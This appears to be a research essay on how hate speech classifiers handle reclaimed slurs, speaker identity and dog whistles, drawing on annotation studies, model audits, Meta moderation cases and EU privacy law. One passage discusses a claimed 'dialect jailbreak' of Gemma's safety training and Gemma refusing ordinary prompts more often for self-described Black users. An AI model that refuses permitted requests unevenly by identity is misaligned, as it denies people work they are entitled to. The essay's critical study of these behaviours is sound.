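The annotators of QueerReclaimLex worked from a shared definition of harm, whereas Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked insiders for their own opinions. Their corpus, IYKYK, contains 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. They recruited 21 annotators from communities that have reclaimed these words, through organisations for Black, queer and female AI researchers. At least five annotators judged each post.

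The annotators said whether the slur was used in a derogatory way, whom it was aimed at, and in what context the writer used it. Assuming the writer was an insider, they also chose between pride reclamation, insular reclamation and neither. Finally, they said whether they would want a classifier to report the post as hate speech if an insider had written it, and whether they would if an outsider had.

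The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They note that 0.80 counts as high.

| Question | N-word | F-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Whom is the slur aimed at? | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Which kind of reclamation, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Report it if an insider wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
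| Report it if an outsider wrote it? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Average of all seven questions | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

Some posts were hard to understand. One reader took a tweet about wanting a "lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another could make no sense of it. In some posts the f-word meant cigarettes, and in others the b-word meant a dog. Nearly half of the posts came from DynaHate, a collection of texts that people wrote to fool hate speech classifiers, so the annotators may have had no real insider to imagine.

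Personal history also mattered. In an interview, one trans annotator said they did not reclaim the f-word because they thought it belonged to cisgender gay men. On that view, a trans woman who uses the word is an outsider, although many people would include her in the group it targets.

Alpha can be low even when most answers match. If nearly everyone would report nearly every n-word post by an outsider, and the few exceptions are scattered at random, alpha will be close to zero. This may explain the −0.06, but it is less likely to explain the low alpha for the question about reclamation, where all annotators chose the same option for only 3% to 7% of posts, and that option was almost always "neither".

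To find which features were associated with annotators wanting to report a post, Chance and colleagues trained a model to predict the annotators' answers. The model used the author's supposed group most often. Whether the annotator considered the use derogatory and whether the slur was aimed at the author were also prominent. For the n-word, the model relied more on whether the use was considered derogatory than on the author's group. These rankings show how often the model used each feature, not the size or direction of its effect. They also favoured the author's group because it was the only thing that differed between the two versions of each post.

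Annotators were also more likely to change their answer based on the author's group when they saw pride reclamation in a post, but this result was not statistically significant. A developer can't just add "derogatory" to a classifier as a feature, because the annotators often disagreed about which posts were derogatory.

The researchers also compared Perspective's identity attack score with the share of annotators who would report each post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.42 when the writer was an insider and 0.14 when the writer was an outsider, so Perspective scored these posts much as if outsiders had written them all. Every n-word post scored at least 0.40, and one of the largest overestimates was for "this n-word DOUBLED DOWN????". For the b-word, which is far more common in mainstream speech, the gaps were 0.18 for insiders and 0.22 for outsiders.

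### Whether a post has a correct label

These disagreements are a problem for any test that marks a classifier's verdicts as right or wrong. Some of them arose because the annotators saw no profile, thread or replies, so each had to imagine a situation. In those cases, a post may have a correct label that nobody could work out from its text. But even when annotators were told to assume the writer was an insider, which settled one important fact, their agreement about reporting was no higher than 0.20.

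Other disagreements are about values. Two Black readers can picture the same writer and audience but disagree about whether anyone should use the n-word in public. More context or more annotators won't settle that question. Annotators hired from a community know how it uses a word, but one annotator's opinion doesn't represent the whole community's.

Annotators can agree more when they are given a definition. The annotators of QueerReclaimLex reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 on posts by supposed insiders, although the criteria already determined the label in many of those cases. The researchers also dropped 88 texts to which the two annotators had given opposite labels. A label can therefore be correct under a policy even when the people the policy protects disagree about what it should be.

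The wording of the question can reverse the typical answer. When the IYKYK annotators assumed nothing about the writer, they judged the slur's use derogatory in 58.5% of their answers. When they assumed the writer was an insider, the majority judged the use reclaimed in about 59% of the posts, according to Chance and Chang.

Many datasets settle disagreements by majority vote, which gives a post with a five-to-four vote the same label as one with a nine-to-zero vote. Keeping the vote shares would let developers distinguish a classifier that contradicts all nine community members from one that agrees with four of them. The site's operator would still have to decide whether to remove a post that a third of the community wants gone.

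### The audit of eight models

Chance and Chang's audit compared models' classifications with majority labels from IYKYK. It covered four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective for comparison. The researchers had the general-purpose models and OpenAI's service classify each slur as reclaimed or derogatory. For the other systems, they counted a flag as "derogatory" and no flag as "reclaimed".

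Cohen's kappa between the models and the majority labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. Models did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where nearly all had a negative kappa and the best, Llama 3, reached 0.04. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service beat that, and only when their prompts defined the two uses and told them to assume the writer was an insider.

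WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, which is a good reason not to use it on a social network. But its developers built it to judge requests to AI systems and the replies, and the audit tested it on standalone social media posts, so the results don't show how it would treat someone who asks a chatbot to proofread a message containing a reclaimed slur.

Llama Guard 3 flagged reclaimed posts with the n-word and the f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. It assigned mostly the same categories to reclaimed and derogatory posts. OpenAI's service gave many reclaimed posts elevated hate or harassment scores, but gave many derogatory posts with the b-word hate scores near zero.

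The labels make the agreement figures hard to interpret. Annotators assumed that every writer was an insider, but the basic prompt did not tell the models to assume this. A model that treated an unknown writer as a possible outsider could therefore differ from the annotators without misreading the post. Chance and Chang also counted the answer "neither" as "derogatory", although a post about smoking "f-words" is neither reclaimed nor derogatory.

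For the n-word, the labels may be close to random. When Chance and colleagues merged the two kinds of reclamation, as the audit does, agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The models' results follow the same order. Even an excellent classifier couldn't reliably match a majority label if another panel of insiders might well have chosen a different one. The low kappa for the n-word is therefore weak evidence that models are worse at interpreting it than the other two words.

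How often a system flags posts is firmer evidence because it depends less on the labels. A system that flags nearly all posts must be flagging nearly all the reclaimed ones, even if the labels are wrong about which ones those are. The models' explanations also suggest a difference between the slurs. The models mentioned LGBTQ people unprompted when explaining reclaimed uses of the f-word, but seldom mentioned Black people when explaining reclaimed uses of the n-word.

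### Why a reclamation clause raised ShieldGemma's score

ShieldGemma takes a written policy as input, so Chance and Chang could add a clause stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. With this clause, its F1 for identifying reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The clause lowered the model's estimated probability of a violation by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. With the threshold at 0.5, a drop of 0.13 changes the classification only of posts that had scored between 0.5 and 0.63.

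A general fall in scores can raise F1 even if a model can't tell the two uses apart. For reclaimed posts,

F1 = 2 × reclaimed posts cleared / (all posts cleared + all reclaimed posts).

About 177 of the 300 posts have the label "reclaimed". Imagine a model that ignores the text and flags posts at random:

| Share of posts flagged | Reclaimed posts cleared | Derogatory posts cleared | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
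| Two thirds | 59 | 41 | 0.43 |
| One third | 118 | 82 | 0.63 |
| None | 177 | 123 | 0.74 |

Flagging fewer posts improves this model's score almost as much as ShieldGemma's improved, and switching the model off gives a better score than ShieldGemma achieved with the clause. Most posts in this corpus are reclaimed uses, and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, so any change that made it more lenient would probably have improved its score. A more lenient model will also miss more derogatory posts.

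The average drop was larger for reclaimed posts, so the clause may have had a small selective effect, but it wasn't consistent across slurs. For the n-word, scores dropped by 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, and for the b-word, scores for derogatory posts fell further. A better measure of how well the scores separate the two groups is how often a randomly chosen derogatory post scores higher than a randomly chosen reclaimed one, because this doesn't change when every score falls by the same amount.

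### Effects on people who overhear

Even if a classifier recognised every reclaimed use of a slur, some of the people who come across the word might still be worse off. *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska, 2026, *European Journal of Social Psychology*) reports three experiments in Poland that tested this. *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes the procedure.

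In the first experiment, 489 heterosexual adults believed they were evaluating audio software. Some heard neutral statements about gay people, and others heard clips containing an anti-gay slur. The researchers told half of the slur group that the recording came from a pride parade, and the other half that it came from an unspecified public gathering. All participants then rated the offensiveness of new clips of ordinary anti-gay hate speech and answered questions about their acceptance of gay people.

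Conservatives and moderates who had heard the "pride parade" clips rated the later hate speech as less offensive than did those who had heard neutral statements. This desensitisation was associated with lower acceptance of gay people, for example as neighbours or relatives. Liberals showed no significant desensitisation. The second experiment found the same pattern among 242 conservatives.

The third experiment involved 181 gay participants. Their mood fell about as much after the "pride parade" clips as after ordinary hate speech, and hearing the reclaimed use first did not protect them from the hate speech that followed. The researchers found no effect on the participants' sense of power or on internalised homophobia (contempt for their own orientation).

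The results fit earlier research on hate speech. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) used two national surveys and an experiment with 76 people to argue, in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*, that repeated exposure makes people less sensitive to hate speech and more prejudiced against its targets. The results are also what we would expect from Herbert's argument when listeners don't recognise a reclaimed use.

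But the experiments tested a limited kind of reclamation. Participants overheard strangers in short recordings, and only the researchers' description of the setting indicated that the slurs were used in a friendly way. A message from a friend has a different audience, and the sender and recipient share a history. Attitudes to gay people in Poland may also have influenced the results, and the experiments covered only one kind of slur.

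Studies of people who apply slurs to themselves have had mixed results. *When is self-labeling seen as reclaiming?* (Sturaro, Suitner and Fasoli, 2023) found that sexual minorities considered self-labelling with a slur less offensive and more powerful than heterosexuals did. *The use and perception of reclaimed group labels for lesbian women and gay men* (Klysing, Braun and colleagues, 2024) found that a gay man who used a derogatory label seemed less able to act for himself than one who used another label. The choice of label did not affect how powerful lesbian women seemed.

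Whether a classifier should consider effects on bystanders depends on the policy. Under a policy against attacks on a group, a friendly greeting that contains a reclaimed slur is not a violation, even if it makes a conservative stranger less sensitive to hate speech. A policy that aims to limit readers' exposure to slurs could count that effect as a reason to act. The case for acting is stronger for a public post than for a message between friends, because strangers are much more likely to see the post.

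## The speaker's identity as evidence

If a classifier knew who had written a post, it could often tell whether a slur was a greeting or an attack. The argument for giving it that information has three premises:

1. Some words are hostile from one speaker and friendly from another.
2. The text often doesn't reveal who the speaker is.
3. A fair verdict depends on whatever makes the post hostile or friendly.

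It follows that a fair classifier sometimes needs to know something about the speaker that isn't in the text.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In a study by Dorn and colleagues, annotators were far more likely to label a text harmful when they assumed the writer was an outsider. In another experiment, annotators found tweets in African American English less offensive when asked to consider the writer's likely race.

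Group membership doesn't determine what a speaker is doing. A rule that exempted gay writers, for example, would leave a gay man without protection when another gay man used an anti-gay slur to humiliate him. Outsiders can use slurs without attacking anyone, as when a journalist quotes a politician's insult or a mother writes to a school about what other pupils called her son. Members of a community also disagree about who counts as an insider.

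The second premise is true of many posts, but not all. A writer who posts "us f-words need to stick together" says they belong to the group, and other messages in a thread can show that two people are friends. When neither the text nor the thread provides such evidence, the site's operator would usually have to guess the writer's race or sexual orientation.

The third premise could refer to either of two uses of identity. Identity can help a reader interpret a post. For example, a reader who knows that the writer is gay may take "us f-words" as sincere and not as mockery. But an operator could also use identity to apply a base rate, flagging a post because posts with that slur from people outside the group are usually hostile. As with dialect, this means judging the writer by what other people wrote. Fairness supports using identity to interpret a post, but not to judge it by a group average.

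### A thousand posts with a slur

An invented example shows how much identity could help. Of 1,000 posts containing a slur, members of the targeted group wrote 600, of which 60 are hostile. Outsiders wrote the other 400, of which 320 are hostile. The operator could flag every post, no posts, or only those by outsiders. If the operator has to guess who is an outsider, suppose one guess in five is wrong. The operator could also use a classifier that ignores identity and reads each message. Suppose it is right 90% of the time.

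| Method | Harmless posts flagged: members / outsiders | Hostile posts missed: members / outsiders | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 540 / 80 | 0 / 0 | 620 |
| Flag nothing | 0 / 0 | 60 / 320 | 380 |
| Flag outsiders, identity known | 0 / 80 | 60 / 0 | 140 |
| Flag outsiders, identity guessed | 108 / 64 | 48 / 64 | 284 |
| Read the message | 54 / 8 | 6 / 32 | 100 |

A classifier with perfect data on speakers' identities makes far fewer errors by flagging only outsiders' posts than by flagging every post or none. But this rule removes all 80 harmless posts by outsiders, including any by the journalist and the mother, and leaves up all 60 hostile posts by members.

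Wrong guesses quickly erode the advantage. If the operator guesses a writer's identity correctly, the verdict is wrong for 14% of posts, and if the guess is wrong, the verdict is wrong for 86%. If e is the share of wrong guesses, then

errors = 140 × (1 − e) + 860 × e = 140 + 720e.

When one in three guesses about the speaker's identity is wrong, this method makes 380 errors, as many as flagging nothing. A classifier that reads messages needs only about 72% accuracy to beat identity guesses that are wrong one time in five, and just over 86% to beat perfect knowledge of identity.

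An operator could also combine identity with a reading of the message, but this doesn't always help. Suppose the 90% accuracy holds for every kind of post. The classifier would flag 54 hostile and 54 harmless posts by members, so overruling those flags would remove as many errors as it added. Most of the outsiders' posts it clears are harmless, so the operator should accept its classifications of outsiders' posts. Even perfect knowledge of identity would therefore leave the total at 100 errors.

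The speaker's identity is most useful when a classifier is only moderately accurate. At 85% accuracy, the classifier alone would make 150 errors. Clearing all members' posts and using the classifier only on outsiders' posts would reduce this to 120, but members who abuse other members would then face no moderation.

Current models may not classify isolated posts even that well. In the audit by Chance and Chang, no model came close to 90% agreement with the community's majority labels, although those labels were themselves unreliable. The audit also suggests that identifying the speaker doesn't always improve a model's labels. When the prompt described in-group use and defined the two kinds of use, Gemma 2 corrected more labels than it made wrong, but most of the labels that Llama 3 and WildChat changed became wrong. The prompt added several things at once, so the audit can't isolate the effect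 of identity.

### Author biographies in MultiPRIDE

A more direct test gives systems information about real authors. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 19 teams built systems to decide whether a post used an LGBTQ-related term in a reclaimed way. In one task the systems saw only the post, while in another, for Italian and Spanish, they could also use the author's profile biography.

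The organisers collected 4,983 posts from 2020 to 2022, mainly from Twitter. They searched for slurs and identity terms, then kept posts that also contained words such as "pride", "rainbow" or "rights". Five native speakers labelled each post, and a majority vote decided the final label. The teams trained their systems on 60% of the posts, and the organisers tested them on the rest. The main measure was macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for reclaimed and non-reclaimed posts.

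| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Share labelled reclaimed | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best score, post only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Best score, post and biography | 0.90 | 0.74 | not tested |
| Organisers' baseline, post only | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Organisers' baseline, post and biography | 0.90 | 0.70 | not tested |

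Adding biographies lowered scores in 15 of the 24 comparisons the organisers list, which include their own baseline, and raised them in nine. The largest gain was 0.03. The largest loss was 0.15, for a Spanish system that found only about 3% of the reclaimed posts once it had the biographies.

The organisers had expected an improvement, because reclamation depends heavily on who is writing. Two of the teams with large losses blamed irrelevant text. Many biographies contained phrases like "Music lover" or "Madrid", which don't show whether the writer belongs to the group and can make a model rely less on the post. Some biographies did help, at least in principle. One Spanish author wrote in her biography that people called her a feminist, a leftist and a slur for lesbians, and in her post she warmly greeted all of these groups. But that post also had a Pride hashtag, so a system could probably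 have recognised the friendly use without the biography.

The posts may have contained unusually strong clues. In the Italian test set, respelled forms of the f-word appeared about 60 times, always in reclaimed posts, while 451 of the 456 posts with "trans" were not reclaimed. A system could classify many of these posts correctly just by recognising the word. Searching for words like "pride" also favoured posts in which the writer's attitude was explicit, so biographies might be more useful for a message without such clues, such as "dinner at eight, f-words".

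The results show that biographies added little to these posts, but knowing the writer's identity might still help. The results also don't measure how well the systems detect abuse, because "not reclaimed" includes neutral uses of words like "trans" as well as attacks.

Low agreement on the English data makes even the scores without biographies hard to interpret. One of the organisers' examples of a reclaimed use comes from a writer who says they use the t-word only when working on cars, which does not seem to reclaim the word.

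### Inferring membership

If biographies contain too much irrelevant text, a developer could try to extract only the signs of membership. In *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026) built a system to do this for the Italian and Spanish posts.

They first used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to label whether each post and biography together suggested affiliation or solidarity with the LGBTQ community. It labeled about 40% of authors in each language as showing such signs. They then trained a smaller model, the user encoder, to predict these labels. Its predictions matched the labels 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish.

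A second model, the text encoder, learned to detect reclaimed use directly. Each encoder turned the post and biography into a list of numbers, and the system combined the two lists:

combined = g × text representation + (1 − g) × user representation.

The weight g lies between 0 and 1 and can differ for each number in the list. The system learns how to set it for each post, so it can rely more on signs of affiliation for some posts and more on the wording for others.

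In development tests, the combined system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single model that received the same post and biography. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the paper calls the systems equivalent. Five runs per system are too few to establish equivalence, but the results give no sign that the combined system is better. In the competition, the pair's best Italian entry scored 0.86, below the 0.90 of the organisers' much simpler baseline.

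The user encoder's accuracy of 75% to 79% isn't comparable to the four-in-five accuracy in the invented example, though the figures are close, because it measures agreement with another model's predictions, which nobody checked with the people who wrote the posts. Those predictions also counted solidarity as affiliation, so a straight ally could be labeled as affiliated. The encoder needed the post as well as the biography, because it did worse in preliminary tests with the biography alone, so its estimate of who was speaking depended partly on the same words the system was meant to interpret.

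Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge that affiliation doesn't imply reclaimed use, since members also criticise each other and use identity terms neutrally. Their system also made more basic errors, such as classifying as reclaimed an Italian tweet whose writer used slurs for gay people and lesbians and hoped the coronavirus would "clean up" among them. The researchers suggest the system may sometimes treat particular slurs as signs of reclamation, whatever the surrounding text.

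### When "I" is not enough

First-person wording is a more readily available clue to membership, because people who reclaim a slur often apply it to themselves, as in "I'm a proud f-word". In *Ghavidel-Rajabi at MultiPRIDE*, Rajabi, Ghavidel and Ghahremani (2026) describe this as a central part of how English speakers reclaim slurs. They measured 61 properties of each post, such as its length, sentiment and share of first-person pronouns. A ranking algorithm chose the most predictive properties for each language, and a neural network combined them with a language model's representation of the post.

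The approach took first place in Italian, where the top-ranked property was the length of the post. In English, the top-ranked property was the share of first-person pronouns, and the system rarely detected reclaimed use. Judging by the published scores, it labelled only 23 of 685 test posts as reclaimed and was right about six of them. It missed the other 53 reclaimed posts.

One of the system's errors shows why pronouns are weak evidence. A writer described the only time someone had called them the f-word, and said they had punched the person. The post is full of "me" and "I", and the system labelled it reclaimed, but the writer was the target of the slur and did not adopt it. The system also missed a post that began "Proud f-word reporting in". Rajabi and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs to identify who applies the slur to whom.

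The lesson is sensible, but pronouns may not explain the collapse. The ranking gave the pronoun measure little weight, and it came from a separate algorithm, so it doesn't show how much the final network relied on pronouns. The training data also contained only 88 reclaimed English posts. Other teams struggled with the same data, and the best English system found 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the test set.

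### Stated identity and dialect

A developer could also tell a language model who is speaking, or rely on the model to infer it from dialect. Malik, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Who Speaks Matters*, compared how these two signals affect hate speech classification. They started with 3,000 sentences, 600 of them hateful. In one version, they put a phrase such as "The Indian person said" before each sentence. In the other, the language model Llama 3 8B rewrote each sentence in a dialect associated with the group. Four models, all now superseded, classified each version.

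The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed for two of the five groups tested.

| Model | African American: stated / dialect | British: stated / dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 24.0% / 14.4% | 12.7% / 12.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.7% / 10.1% | 3.2% / 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.3% / 20.0% | 10.0% / 20.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.3% / 8.5% | 1.8% / 10.5% |

Every model except the smallest changed its verdict more often in response to dialect than to a stated identity. In three of the four models, British dialect changed at least as many verdicts as African American dialect. But Malik and colleagues report that sentences the models had judged harmless were more likely to be relabeled "hateful" with African American or Jamaican markers than with the others.

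Some of the changes probably reflect altered meaning. The "British" version of a sentence about wanting to shoot children replaced the shooting with "a good ol' fashioned British bashing", so a milder verdict might be reasonable. In 372 of the 15,000 rewrites, Llama returned a refusal message instead of the sentence. If most of those came from hateful sentences, they would account for up to 2.5 percentage points of the changes. The stated version is also flawed, because "The Indian person said" turns a statement into a report of what someone else said. A control version with "The person said" would have separated the effect of ethnicity from that of quotation.

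*Dialect vs Demographics* compared the same two signals in requests to chatbots. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 received 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics, with an instruction to respond in one sentence. Some prompts began with a short self-description, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others omitted this and gave the instruction in AAE, Singapore English or standard English.

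Gemma was the only model that refused to answer any prompts. It refused 7.5 percentage points more often when the user self-described as Black than when the user self-described as white. Almost all of this difference disappeared when the prompt signalled Black identity through African American English. The paper calls this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training.

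The paper's own counts suggest a simpler explanation, that self-descriptions made Gemma less compliant, especially when the user said he was Black. Of 1,743 refusals, only 38 cited a policy or a clear inability to help. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as a request for the full prompt. Prompts with a self-description produced 1,478 of these evasions and prompts without one produced 227. AAE instructions led to 116 and standard English instructions to 95, so AAE did not make Gemma more compliant than standard English did.

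Both experiments suggest that stating someone's identity can change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to what a message means, though neither focused on slurs, where identity can legitimately change the verdict. A developer who adds "the author is Black" to a classifier's input should therefore test the classifier on messages where race is irrelevant, as well as on reclaimed slurs.

### What Meta asks its moderators to judge

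Meta's rule on slurs depends on the speaker's intention, so moderators don't have to establish the speaker's identity. Its *Hateful conduct* policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads prohibits content that describes or attacks people with slurs. The policy allows slurs used "self-referentially or in an empowering way" if the speaker's intention is clear, and also allows people to quote a slur to condemn or report it. Meta may remove a post when the intention is unclear. Its *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertisers prohibit slurs in any context.

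Moderators can misapply this rule even when the evidence is clear. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them, considered an example in *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022). In November 2021, an Instagram account devoted to queer life in Arab culture posted pictures of Arabic insults for effeminate men. In the caption, the author said they had been a target of one of these words, didn't encourage their use, and wanted "to reclaim [the] power of such hurtful terms".

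Five moderators, all fluent in Arabic, reviewed the post. The first left it up, the second removed it, the third restored it on appeal, and after a further complaint the last two decided it should come down. Meta restored the post only because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked for an internal review. Meta couldn't explain the mistakes because it didn't require moderators to record their reasons.

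The author had disclosed everything a moderator needed, so more information about identity would not have solved the problem. The Oversight Board held that a statement of intent should alert moderators to a possible exception, but that one is not always necessary or sufficient. Context can make the intention clear without it.

Similar mistakes have continued. In *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025), Meta admitted wrongly removing a post in which a drag performer described themself with a form of the f-word. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more posts that Meta wrongly removed, then restored after the Board raised them. Two were videos of people describing themselves with the Greek or Turkish equivalent of the f-word.

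The other three posts show why a test of whether the writer belongs to the targeted group would be too narrow. An Ecuadorian user affectionately called a friend by a word that has been used against Indigenous and mixed-ancestry Ecuadorians. Meta restored the comment because the word is often a term of endearment in Ecuador. A video about an anti-colonial revolutionary in India repeated a term used against Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, but its caption made clear that the subject was history. In a rap battle, a white performer answered a Black rival's lyrics by replacing the n-word with a slur for white people, and the exchange made sense only in light of the earlier performance.

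These cases can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, because the Board selected them from users' appeals. Meta has not yet published the enforcement accuracy figures the Board has asked for.

### Limits in EU law

A platform that inferred identity would face legal limits in the European Union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, or data about a person's sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

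The prohibition also covers inferences. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required some people to publish their partners' names. It ruled that information which reveals sexual orientation only indirectly, as a partner's name can, has the same protection. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A classifier that labelled writers as probably gay would therefore seem to need an exception, even if it was meant to protect their posts and many of its guesses were wrong.

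A public biography may not provide a broad enough exception. In 2024 the court ruled on a complaint by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. It held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation for personalised advertising. Moderation has a different purpose, but the ruling suggests that a public statement doesn't permit a company to search the rest of someone's activity for more evidence.

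It is less clear how the law treats a system like Tedeschini and Fasulo's, which can use signs of affiliation internally without displaying a label for each author. They recognise the risks to privacy and consent, and say on their project page that they don't endorse using the system to identify or expose anyone's LGBTQ identity. A company that stored guesses about users' LGBTQ identity would still put users at risk in countries that punish homosexuality.

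### Disclosed and inferred identity

A writer's own statement of identity is usually better evidence than a model's inference. Writers know their own identity and have chosen to share it, and a moderator can see the statement that the decision relies on. A disclosure within the post, as in "us f-words need to stick together", also helps show how the writer means the slur. An inferred label may rest on stereotypes. For example, a system that guessed race from dialect would deny Black writers who don't use African American English the benefit of the doubt it gives to those who do.

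Self-disclosed identity is also imperfect evidence. A harasser can add a rainbow flag to a profile, and a sincere claim of membership doesn't make an attack harmless. Many people also have good reasons not to disclose, so an operator can't treat silence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

The 1,000-post example shows how many errors that assumption could cause. Suppose a site flags every post with a slur unless the writer has claimed membership. Half of the members have done so, at the same rate for hostile and harmless posts, and no outsider falsely claims membership. The site would flag 350 harmless posts and miss 30 hostile ones, a total of 380 errors, which is as many as it would make if it flagged nothing.

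An operator can avoid this by using disclosure to help interpret a post and never counting its absence against the writer. It can also wait to ask for disclosure until the writer disputes a decision. Meta now lets users add context when they appeal, although the Oversight Board says Meta hasn't told it which countries and languages have the feature. Waiting lets the writer choose whether to disclose, but the post may stay down during the appeal, and some people will give up a post rather than tell a company that they are gay.

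## Coded vocabulary of hateful groups

White supremacists recognise one another partly by their words, as drag performers and speakers of AAE do, but some white supremacist words also express the group's hatred. This makes the vocabulary of hateful groups a difficult case for a developer who accepts the arguments about dialect and decides never to count a word against a writer because of the group that uses it.

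Some coded vocabulary consists of dog whistles, expressions with an ordinary meaning for most hearers and a second, often hostile, meaning for insiders. When a politician attacks the "cosmopolitan elite", many people hear a complaint about worldly city dwellers, and others hear an attack on Jews. Outsiders usually don't realize they have missed the second meaning. Hateful groups also use slang that outsiders can't understand at all, which *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) calls a cryptolect. Incels ("involuntary celibates"), whose online forums are known for misogyny and praise of violence, have coined hundreds of such words, many ending in "-cel". An outsider who reads a post full of these words knows that they have missed something.

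### How insiders hear the second meaning

In *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, McCready (2020) explains how hearers interpret a dog whistle in two steps. They first work out what kind of person is speaking, which linguists call the speaker's persona, and then use that to interpret the message. In 2014 the US congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", where men were not working. Some hearers took "inner cities" to mean African American neighbourhoods, while others heard only a comment about a place. Another member of Congress called the remark a "thinly veiled racial attack".

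Some dog whistles reveal the speaker's persona without adding to the message. In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush mentioned the "wonder-working power" of the American people, a phrase that evangelical Christians associate with Jesus. The phrase suggested to them that Bush shared their faith, and it was not hateful.

McCready describes the first step with Bayes' rule. If p is a persona and m is the message, then

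P(p | m) ∝ P(p) × P(m | p).

Suppose two hearers each think there is a 10% chance that a speaker is an antisemite. One knows antisemitic forums and believes that 20% of antisemites would use a certain phrase, compared with 1% of other people. After hearing the phrase, this hearer puts the chance at 69%. The other believes that 1% of each group would use it, so their estimate stays at 10%. The speaker gains if the first hearer approves of antisemites and the second would have objected if they had recognized the phrase.

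McCready argues that the hidden meaning of a dog whistle is not part of what the words conventionally mean. Someone can understand "welfare" without knowing its racial associations, but fully understanding a slur requires knowing that it is derogatory. Speakers can therefore deny the hidden meaning of a dog whistle, whereas someone who has used a slur can't coherently claim to have nothing against the group. The effect of a dog whistle still depends on the particular words, since "downtown neighborhoods" doesn't have the associations of "inner city".

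This account fits only what *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) calls an "overt code", a message that insiders knowingly decode. Saul (2018) describes other coded messages that influence people who don't notice them. In one experiment, researchers asked people whether they would rather spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes. Answers were unrelated to racial attitudes unless the researchers added "inner city" before "criminals", in which case people who held negative stereotypes of Black people were more likely to choose prisons.

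### Recognising dog whistles

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles from academic research, journalism and community wikis. The racist, antisemitic and transphobic categories each have more than 70 entries. They asked GPT-3, a long-obsolete language model, what each term meant. Some prompts included a definition of "dog whistle", and some asked what the term "secretly" means. The table shows how often GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning.

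| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning of 80% of the terms in response to at least one prompt, but of fewer when asked plainly. It did much better on terms from political speech than on terms from the internet. Every term in the test was a dog whistle, so the results don't show how often GPT-3 would have attributed a sinister meaning to an innocent phrase. Mendelsohn and colleagues also found that Perspective could miss coded hate, because it gave hateful sentences lower toxicity scores when they referred to their target in code.

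A classifier has to decide whether a particular use of a term is coded. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit comments and US congressional speeches for the glossary's terms and found about 7 million matches. For each term, they gave GPT-4 its coded meaning and a set of passages containing it, and asked which uses were coded. They did this three times and kept only the passages GPT-4 labeled as coded every time. This left 16,550 coded uses of 298 dog whistles from a sample of just over 100,000 matches.

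In the best preliminary test, which used only 124 hand-picked examples, 96% of the uses GPT-4 called coded were coded. When the researchers checked 400 passages from the finished dataset, the figure was 85%. It rose to 89% when they also counted coded meanings missing from the glossary, such as "terrorists" as an insult for liberals.

If the 85% figure holds for the whole dataset, about 14,100 of the 16,550 passages were coded in the glossary's sense. The method favoured precision, so it discarded some coded uses. But coded uses would make up even half of the original sample only if GPT-4 had missed more than 70% of them. So a filter that flagged every match would probably have flagged mostly ordinary speech, even though the Reddit comments came from 45 controversial forums.

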